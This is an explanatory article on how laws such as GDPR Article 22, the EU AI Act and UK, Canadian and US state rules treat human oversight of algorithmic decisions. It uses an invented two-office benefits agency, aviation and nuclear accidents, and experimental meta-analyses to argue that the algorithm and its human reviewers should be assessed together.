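# Regulating joint human-algorithm decision systems

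## What is a joint human-algorithm system, and why regulate it as one thing?

Government agencies, hospitals, courts, banks and employers use software to help make many decisions about people. A program scores a benefit claim for signs of fraud, a defendant for the risk of another offence, or a scan for signs of cancer, and an official, judge or doctor then decides what to do. A joint human-algorithm system, or joint system for short, is everything that produces the decision: the algorithm, the people who use or check it, the interface between them, and working arrangements such as how many cases each person handles and who may overrule the computer. Lawyers started studying these systems recently, but engineers in aviation and nuclear power have worked on them for much longer, because in those industries a mismatch between machine and operator can destroy an aircraft or a reactor.

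### The vocabulary

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out when something triggers it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the word for everything from simple automatic rules to artificial intelligence. This broad definition is useful because a crude checklist and a neural network can both stop someone's rent money.

In automation, the algorithm's output takes effect directly, as when a payment stops because a score crosses a threshold. With assistance, a person makes the decision, informed by the output. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, builds on this distinction in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), an essay for the European Corporate Governance Institute.

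Writers also describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", often loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms more precisely. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out until they act, and on the loop if the system runs by itself but they can stop or change what it does. A compulsory signature therefore puts the signer in the loop, however routine signing has become. Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" for both positions, and they deliberately include people who have no real influence, because lawmakers so often put such people there. Holding either position guarantees little. Baum and Laux stress that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. In a busy office, the person needs time and motive as well. Oversight is meaningful when the person has all of these, and is otherwise formal approval.

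Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the system's task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move up and down, no human has been in the loop since lift operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, an agency can truthfully report that a caseworker makes every decision to stop a payment, even though no human decides which claimants come under suspicion.

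The provider is whoever builds the algorithmic system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is whoever uses it to make decisions. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act. The overseer is the person whose job is to check, correct or stop the output, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. An override is an overseer's decision to depart from the algorithm's output.

### One algorithm, two offices

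The example throughout is an invented benefits agency that pays housing support. It buys a program from a software company to read claims and flag those that look fraudulent. When the program flags a claim, a caseworker opens the file and decides whether to stop the payment. The company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, the caseworker is the overseer (and a gate), and the claimant is the affected person.

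Suppose the agency runs the same program in two offices, Riverside and Hilltop. Each receives 1,000 flags a month, 400 on fraudulent claims and 600 on honest ones. The caseworkers have the same training and ability. Riverside has ten caseworkers, which leaves about 90 minutes for each flag, and they can release a payment themselves. Hilltop has two, who have 18 minutes for each flag and need a supervisor to sign off on any release. The supervisor approves half of the requests.

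With 90 minutes, a caseworker clears 80% of the honest claims and wrongly clears 10% of the fraudulent ones. With 18 minutes, the caseworker rarely has time to ring an employer or find a missing letter, so they accept most flags and clear only 20% of the honest claims and 2.5% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Riverside | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each flagged claim | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
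| Who can release a payment | The caseworker | A supervisor, at the caseworker's request |
| Honest claims stopped, of 600 | 120 | 540 |
| Fraudulent claims stopped, of 400 | 360 | 395 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 840 | 455 |

The numbers are made up, and others would give a smaller or larger gap, but in this example Hilltop's two handicaps compound each other. If the agency gives the Hilltop caseworkers authority to release payments but leaves their caseload unchanged, wrongful stops fall from 540 to 480. If it gives them Riverside's caseload but keeps the supervisor, wrongful stops fall to 360. If it does both, they fall to 120. The reforms prevent 60 and 180 wrongful stops separately but 420 together, so an agency that tried them one at a time would underrate both. Hilltop also stops slightly more fraud, so a manager who counts only fraud stopped will think it is the better office.

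Michigan's unemployment insurance agency once ran a fraud detection program, MiDAS, with no human in the loop. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began to take their tax refunds and wages when they did not answer. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. In cases where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong, which is high for a process with a human check. Human review may not explain the whole difference, since the cases that reached reviewers may have been unlike the rest.

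### What a rule can aim at

A regulator who wants fewer wrongful stops can write rules for the algorithm, for the person, or for the joint system.

Rules for the algorithm usually require tests of its accuracy and bias. If the program flags honest claimants from one ethnic group twice as often as others, for example, a test of its outputs can reveal this for every office at once, perhaps before anyone loses money. But Riverside and Hilltop use the same program, so any test of the program alone, given the same claims, returns the same result for both. In her ECGI essay, Gillis criticizes regulators in several countries for requiring a human decision-maker and then examining the algorithm as if it decided alone. This mismatch also affects design. Gillis and two co-authors show in a formal model that the best algorithm for automating a decision can differ from the best one for assisting a human.

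Rules for the person require somebody to be present, to have training, or to have formal power to disagree. Current laws contain many such duties. Both offices would pass under most versions of these rules, and even a version that gave Hilltop's caseworkers real authority would leave 480 wrongful stops. Crootof and colleagues explain that individuals can affect a system's output only within the limits of their own capabilities, their resources and what the system lets them do. A regulator can order the Hilltop caseworker to take more care, but the order doesn't give the caseworker more time. Focusing on the last person in the chain also draws attention away from people who acted earlier, such as the engineers who chose the threshold for a flag and the managers who decided that two caseworkers were enough. It also allows policymakers to appear to be acting while they neglect more useful measures.

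Rules for the joint system concern the final decisions people make under real working conditions. Checking those decisions would immediately distinguish Riverside from Hilltop. But a provider cannot measure Hilltop's results before Hilltop installs the program, and results from one office may not hold in another, or in the same office after staff cuts. Good overall results can also hide a faulty algorithm. Riverside makes 840 correct decisions even though three out of five of its program's flags are wrong, and ten caseworkers spend their days correcting those mistakes while honest claimants wait. Tests of the algorithm alone are therefore still useful for diagnosing such problems.

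Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including protecting the dignity of the affected person, giving the public someone to hold responsible, and slowing the process down. Someone might believe that a claimant deserves a hearing from a human being even if it changes no outcomes, and measuring joint performance (the accuracy and fairness of the final decisions) can't settle whether that belief is right.

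### From lists of strengths to the MABA-MABA trap

The practice of dividing work between people and machines by comparing their strengths goes back at least to early air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six things that people seemed to do better than the machines of the day and five that machines seemed to do better. People seemed better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and using judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Later writers called such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The obvious way to use such a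 list is to give each task to whichever is better at it.

The psychologists who drew up the list were more cautious than its nickname suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. They also thought people were poor at monitoring automatic equipment, and suggested that machines should generally monitor people. Their remark about the division of labour, that "we cannot expect a system to work if we overload one man", applies to Hilltop.

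*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) turned such worries into a general argument, drawing mainly on chemical and power plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators are also poorly prepared to take over, because their manual skills and the knowledge they need to diagnose faults fade without use. They also lack a current picture of the plant, which operators under manual control would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, and it requires more skill than ordinary running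 does.

Her sharpest point is that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgment is inadequate for a task, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because they have no basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply to a benefits office, at least not directly, because it concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, and the Hilltop caseworker has 25 files a day. A doubtful claim also doesn't become an emergency within seconds. The loss of skill does apply, since a caseworker who has only ever worked from flags may never learn to investigate a claim without one. The puzzle about judgment applies in part. If their office gives them the chance, caseworkers can find facts the program never had, such as a letter from a landlord, and use them to correct it, even if they are no better at weighing the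 data they both have.

Crootof and colleagues brought this line of thought into legal scholarship as the MABA-MABA trap. Policymakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who is strong at that point, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. This assumption is mistaken because a person who works with a machine does a different job from one who works alone, and the combination brings new sources of failure, such as a confusing interface or a bungled handover. The mistake is tempting because the person is a visible target for regulation and the facts on the lists may well be true. The paper's running example is the self-driving car. People deal with strange debris on the road better than software does, so a policymaker might require the car to hand control to the driver when debris appears. But nobody takes over well at a moment's notice,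 and US safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

None of this is an argument for removing people from decisions. The three lawyers disagree among themselves about the merits of human and machine decisions, and they acknowledge that teams of people and programs for a time played better chess than either did alone. It takes evidence, not just a list of strengths, to tell whether adding a person improves a given kind of decision.

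### Two accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators' instruments indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on a different water level, which looked high, and cut back the emergency cooling water. This uncovered the core, which overheated and partly melted. Without the stuck valve and the misleading instruments, they would have had no reason to cut back the water. The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures, and the changes that followed covered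 training and staffing as well as instruments and controls.

The Boeing 737 Max comes closer to the regulator's problem, because the authorities had examined the machine and made an explicit assumption about the people. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings set off MCAS, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. Boeing had tested this with pilots in a simulator, but by moving the tail stabiliser directly,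 without simulating a faulty sensor. The simulator pilots therefore never experienced the other effects of such a fault, whereas the real crews had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, all at the same time as the MCAS activation.

The NTSB report includes a case similar to that of the two offices. On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault with a different crew. That crew eventually switched off the automatic trim and landed safely, though even their response did not match Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB said it was not analysing the conduct of the pilots who died, and its findings were preliminary at that stage.

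Both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the 737 MAX, later suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a majority staff report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, called this clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. That inference is a little quick, since the report also accused Boeing of a lack of transparency and the regulator of grossly insufficient oversight, and sound rules can fail when people evade them. The NTSB's narrower finding does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the regulator's guidance, and in September 2019 the process that relied on those assumptions was still being used to certify other aircraft.

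## What do present laws require of the algorithm, the person and the two together?

Lawmakers who want to control algorithmic decisions often begin by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Of these, 23 are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about two contested kinds of American risk score, one for criminal defendants and one for families reported to child welfare services. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, news stories, scholarship and the tools' own documentation. Documents found this way show which formulas lawmakers copy from one another, but not what share of the world's laws takes each form.

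### Three formulas

Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. Most are modeled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to face "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have comparable default bans. Policies in Brazil, Uganda and Québec allow such decisions but give the affected person certain protections. Twelve of the 20 let the affected person ask a human to review the decision afterwards.

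Fourteen documents stress human discretion, including all ten on the American risk scores. When critics objected to the child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the county replied that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. Northpointe, the company behind the criminal risk score COMPAS, advised staff to override the score where their professional judgment differed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular because a score cannot improve sentences if it is not allowed to change them. The court might answer that a score can inform a sentence without determining it. Even so,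 nobody in the case had to show that judges make better sentencing decisions with the score than without it.

The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The body that then represented Europe's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring requirements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. The third requirement implies that the reviewer needs enough time, since nobody can weigh a whole file in a few minutes, but none of the three covers the reviewer's motive for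 disagreeing, which may matter as much.

### The rubber-stamp loophole

Green and several earlier writers point out that a law against "solely" automated decisions, read literally, stops applying as soon as any human takes part, however little that human does. Many of the systems that cause public anger, such as risk scores in courts and child welfare, already have a human making the final decision, so the rule does not cover them. Where a system does run by itself, the rule gives its deployer a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

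Under a law of this type, a token human reviewer can leave people worse protected than no reviewer. Suppose the invented benefits agency at first stopped payments automatically whenever its program flagged a claim. Claimants could then demand that a human reconsider. If the agency later hires a clerk who confirms each flag with a click, the same payments are stopped, but on a literal reading of the law the claimants lose their right to a human review because a human has already taken part.

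Even where people keep the right to a later review, it is a weak safeguard. Green notes that it puts the burden of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do so. A tenant whose housing support has stopped may lose their flat before the review is over.

Regulators have tried to close the gap by interpreting Article 22 of the GDPR to cover decisions that receive only token human review. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Its guidance and that of the European authorities warned that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

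That test would tell the two offices apart. Riverside's caseworkers depart from 520 of every 1,000 flags, whereas at Hilltop only 65 end with the payment released. But the rate of disagreement depends on the algorithm as well as the reviewer. If 98% of the flags were correct, a perfect caseworker would depart from only 2% of them and would look like a rubber stamp. Green also objects to the policy behind the test, arguing that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

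### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union also narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculates scores but withheld the details. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers, the banks, made the decisions.

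If that argument had succeeded, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the bank that made the decision could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as deciding anything. The Court rejected the argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the applicant's score was low.

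After this judgment, a human at the end of the process no longer settles the matter. A court has to ask how heavily that human relies on the score. To find out, it has to examine the joint system by looking at what people do with the output, because neither the algorithm nor a job description shows this. At Hilltop, 935 of every 1,000 flags lead to a stopped payment, against 480 at Riverside, so the same flag might count as a decision at Hilltop and as advice at Riverside. However, the case involved a score that one company sold to another, and the Court's reasoning applies less surely to an agency that runs the program itself. The Court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly".

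Article 22 offers limited help even when it applies. A deployer may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would most naturally rely on the third exception. None of the exceptions depends on how often the decisions are right.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to face automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate them. The proposal would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. It is in a separate bill from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026, which changed the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery but not Article 22.

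### High-risk status under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so it is much harder to escape the Act by adding a person to the decision. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk and subject to extra duties. One listed use is deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and whether to grant, reduce or revoke them, so the invented agency's program is very probably high-risk.

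The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement has "no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" because it cannot change what the system is for. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so providing it does not exempt a system from that status. The agency's program would be high-risk at Riverside, at Hilltop, and in an office with no caseworkers.

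Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) sets out the four grounds for exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of an activity that a human has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A human's role can serve as evidence for one of these grounds, for instance by showing that the software only prepares a file. But the European Commission says that a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and a program that scores claimants for signs of fraud will normally be profiling them.

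Under the draft, a provider can't avoid regulation by splitting one system into several harmless-looking modules. If the modules together materially influence a decision about an individual, they count as a single system, even if some would be exempt separately. The Commission is therefore willing to judge a combination as a whole when all its parts are software, but it doesn't include the caseworkers. That is sensible for classification, since including them would reopen the loophole, but the duties also treat the software apart from the caseworkers, and there the separation does more harm.

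These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission extended its consultation on them to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider must ensure that the algorithm achieves an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 14, the provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency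 to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 therefore regulates the joint system as the provider imagines it. A provider could satisfy it with a clear screen, a good manual and a visible button for rejecting a flag. Both offices would receive the same screen and button, but at Hilltop a caseworker who pressed the button would only send a request to the supervisor.

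Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor how the system operates and tell the provider about risks. The requirement of authority is relevant to one of Hilltop's two problems. An inspector could object that its caseworkers cannot release a payment, although the agency might reply that the supervisor can. Giving the caseworkers this power would still leave most of the wrongful stops. Preventing more of them takes more time for each file, but the Act does not mention time, so an inspector would have to interpret "support" to include it.

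Another clause of Article 26 makes that reading harder to defend, because it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. An agency could cite this clause to argue that it may decide how many caseworkers to use. Because the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, the provider could limit that freedom by including conditions in them, such as a minimum time for each flag. But a provider that wants to sell its software as a way to save staff has little reason to do so.

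Article 27 comes closest to requiring an examination of the algorithm and the people together. Before first using most of the systems listed in Annex III, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights. So must deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, the people it may affect, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and the plan for when things go wrong, including how complaints are handled. The deployer then notifies the regulator of the result. An honest assessment of Hilltop would cover the program, the two caseworkers and the supervisor. But the article only requires deployers to describe the process, not to measure its results. Hilltop could describe its procedure accurately without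 finding out, or reporting, that it stops nine out of ten of the honest claims the program flags.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required much less. The provider had to design for oversight, and the deployer, then called the "user", had to follow the instructions but kept discretion over its resources. The articles did not require the user to choose competent overseers with real authority, and they did not require an assessment of fundamental rights. Both organisations could have met their obligations without anyone being responsible for how the product and the staff worked together. The final text gives the deployer both the staffing duty and the assessment duty. It also slightly relaxes Article 14, under which overseers need a proper understanding of the system's relevant capacities and limits, whereas the 2021 draft required them to "fully understand" the system. There is still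 no single party responsible for how the system and its overseers work together, but someone must now document how they are supposed to do so.

### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

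The duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but an employer's recruitment software has no final deadline. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical units to new deployers without meeting the requirements. Changes to the rest of the joint system don't end the exemption. For example, an employer could cut its reviewers from ten to two and the exemption would continue, because the software's design would not have changed.

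The text of Articles 14 and 26 remains in place, but for AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission can now limit particular requirements where product law already gives at least equal protection. These include the requirements of Article 14 but not those of Article 26. A hospital might therefore still have to assign competent people to oversee a diagnostic tool, while product law governs how the tool's maker designs it for that oversight.

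The European Parliament and Council also weakened the duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the Article 27 assessment, the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, including an automated tool, and deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This should save work, but makes it easier to complete the assessment without visiting the office where the decisions are made.

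Two smaller changes move towards regulating the joint system. First, legislators acknowledged that harmful bias can come from what deployers do as well as from what providers build, so they allowed deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct that bias. An agency could use this power to check whether its caseworkers and program together stop more honest claims from one ethnic group than from another, though the regulation expressly makes this optional. Second, the Commission's forthcoming guidance on the Act's requirements must now also cover Article 26, where the Commission could clarify whether "support" includes enough time.

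Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give the EU more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it requires too little oversight could criticize the changes in the same way.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and two American states

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies, which use a published questionnaire to sort decisions into four levels of impact. At the two lower levels, an agency may let the system decide alone. At the two upper levels, the 2021 text that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" and states that "the final decision must be made by a human". Later revisions have kept this division. Agencies must also test for bias before launch, obtain an outside review for systems with greater impact, and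 monitor outcomes afterwards. The directive thus requires fairly serious tests of the algorithm and specifies who makes the final decision. Only the monitoring would naturally show how the person and the algorithm perform together, and it would fail to do so if the agency monitored the algorithm's outputs alone.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. They use the third of Green's formulas to define the first, so a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A clerk who approves a decision without reading anything no longer takes it outside the rule, which confirms in statute what the Information Commissioner's Office had said in 2020. When an organisation judges whether involvement is meaningful, it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and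 ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The same Act relaxed the rules for decisions classed as automated. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, although decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. They must tell the affected person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. British law is therefore stricter than before about what counts as a human decision, but it also permits more automated ones. Organisations have less reason to hire a token reviewer now that they can more easily automate a decision openly.

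California's privacy regulator has set out the person's role in the most detail. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or health care, have until January 2027 to comply with its rules. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business must have a human who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses covered by the rules must notify people, give them access to information about how the technology works and, in many cases, let them opt out.

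This makes "meaningful" something an inspector can check. But the test only determines whether these particular duties apply, so a business that passes is exempt from them even if its human reviewer catches no errors. California's separate civil rights rules on employment avoid this problem. They cover software that merely "facilitates" a human's decision, and an employer remains liable for discrimination whoever or whatever produced it. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in such a case.

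Colorado's legislature took a similar approach to scope in its AI Act of 2024, then voted in 2025 to postpone the start from February to June 2026. The original text covered any system that makes a consequential decision or is "a substantial factor" in making one, so having a person sign off on the decision did not exempt the system. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care against discrimination resulting from the system's use. Deployers also had to carry out impact assessments and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Discrimination that results from "use" can include what caseworkers do with a score, so the law covered part of how the person and the algorithm perform together, but not errors that affect everyone equally.

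The table shows how each rule would treat the two offices if it applied to the invented agency.

| Rule | What it tests | Would it tell Hilltop from Riverside? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The joint system, but only for how heavily people rely on the output | Probably, since Hilltop's staff accept nearly every flag |
| EU AI Act | The algorithm's accuracy, the overseer's competence and authority, and a written description of the joint system | On authority, yes; on caseload, only if "support" includes time |
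| Canada's directive | The algorithm before launch, and the presence of a human at the end | Only if the agency monitors final decisions |
| UK Act of 2025 | The person's involvement | Perhaps, depending on how regulators read "meaningful" |
| California's privacy rules | The person's knowledge, review and authority | Yes at first; less surely once caseworkers can release payments |
| Colorado's Act, as passed in 2024 | The algorithm, and discrimination in the joint system's results | Only if the wrongful stops fall unequally on protected groups |

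## Does adding a person make decisions better?

Most of these rules assume that a person who checks an algorithm improves its decisions. Researchers have studied this assumption in hundreds of experiments and in a handful of real courts and agencies. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies compare the joint system with different baselines.

### Better than what?

A researcher can compare the joint system with the person alone, the algorithm alone, or whichever of the two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify photographs of birds. The interface and the algorithm's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

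| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% correct | 81% correct |
| Algorithm alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with algorithm | 69% | 90% |
| Joint system against the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Joint system against the algorithm alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Joint system against the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

In this experiment, AI helped people spot fake reviews. That result is a poor argument for requiring a human reviewer, because adding people to the algorithm lowered accuracy by four points. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an algorithm can rely on studies that compare doctors using it with doctors working alone. A law that puts a person in charge of an algorithm needs evidence that the two together do better than the algorithm alone, but people often cite the first kind of study to support it.

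A person working with an algorithm can easily do better than the algorithm alone if the algorithm is bad. If the invented benefits agency had stopped a payment on every flag, 400 of its 1,000 decisions would have been correct. Hilltop, the overloaded office, gets 455 right, so even its caseworkers improve on the algorithm.

The hardest standard for a joint system is to outperform both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this "synergy" and call an improvement on the person alone "augmentation". A deployer whose joint system lacks synergy would get more accurate decisions by using only the person or only the algorithm.

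A regulator might reasonably accept less than synergy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They say people can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by catching its errors or, most ambitiously, through synergy. An overseer who prevents one disaster but adds several trivial mistakes lowers average accuracy and may still be worth having. Most experiments in this field count all errors equally, so they would miss this benefit.

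### Two reviews, two generations of AI

The hotel and bird results come from one of the studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

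Joint systems outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an algorithm did better than about 74% of people without one. But joint systems did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the algorithm, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That average combines cases where people alone were better than the algorithm, in which the joint system beat both by 0.46, with cases where the algorithm was better, in which the joint system did worse than the algorithm alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output, the arrangement most oversight laws are written for.

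A little of the shortfall may come from the method. Picking the better of two measured scores tends to favour whichever one had good luck, which sets the benchmark too high. This could matter when the person and the algorithm score similarly, but hardly in a case like the hotel reviews, where they were 18 points apart.

Most of these experiments used older, conventional predictive software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. Their run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Joint systems beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

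The evidence suggests that more capable AI has not closed the gap, but it does not show that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, come with a measurement of the AI working alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The remaining effects, more than nine in ten, cannot help a legislator decide whether to require an overseer, because the researchers never measured how the AI would have performed alone.

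The new figures also have weaknesses. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. The AI agents may have misread some papers, although a model from a different company rechecked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. The review mixes decisions with writing and other creative work, and measures of accuracy with measures of speed. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably older than those that offices now use.

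Evidence on doctors who work with language models is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ten studies that met its criteria in a search up to June 2025. Two of these measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation. Together they suggest that doctors with a model were right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the results are compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in accuracy. Two others scored diagnosis and patient management together and found a gain of about five percentage points, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the effect at another hospital could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

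The other results are mixed. Doctors using the model saved no time overall. The quality of their documentation improved, but between 26% and 36% of it contained factual errors. Where researchers also tested the model alone, doctors with the model did not always beat it.

### Students who could adjust a forecast

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what happens when people can change an algorithm's output, and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could choose help from a statistical model's estimate or one from other people. Sele and Chugunova matched the two sources so that the estimates were nearly identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15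 to 20 percentiles.

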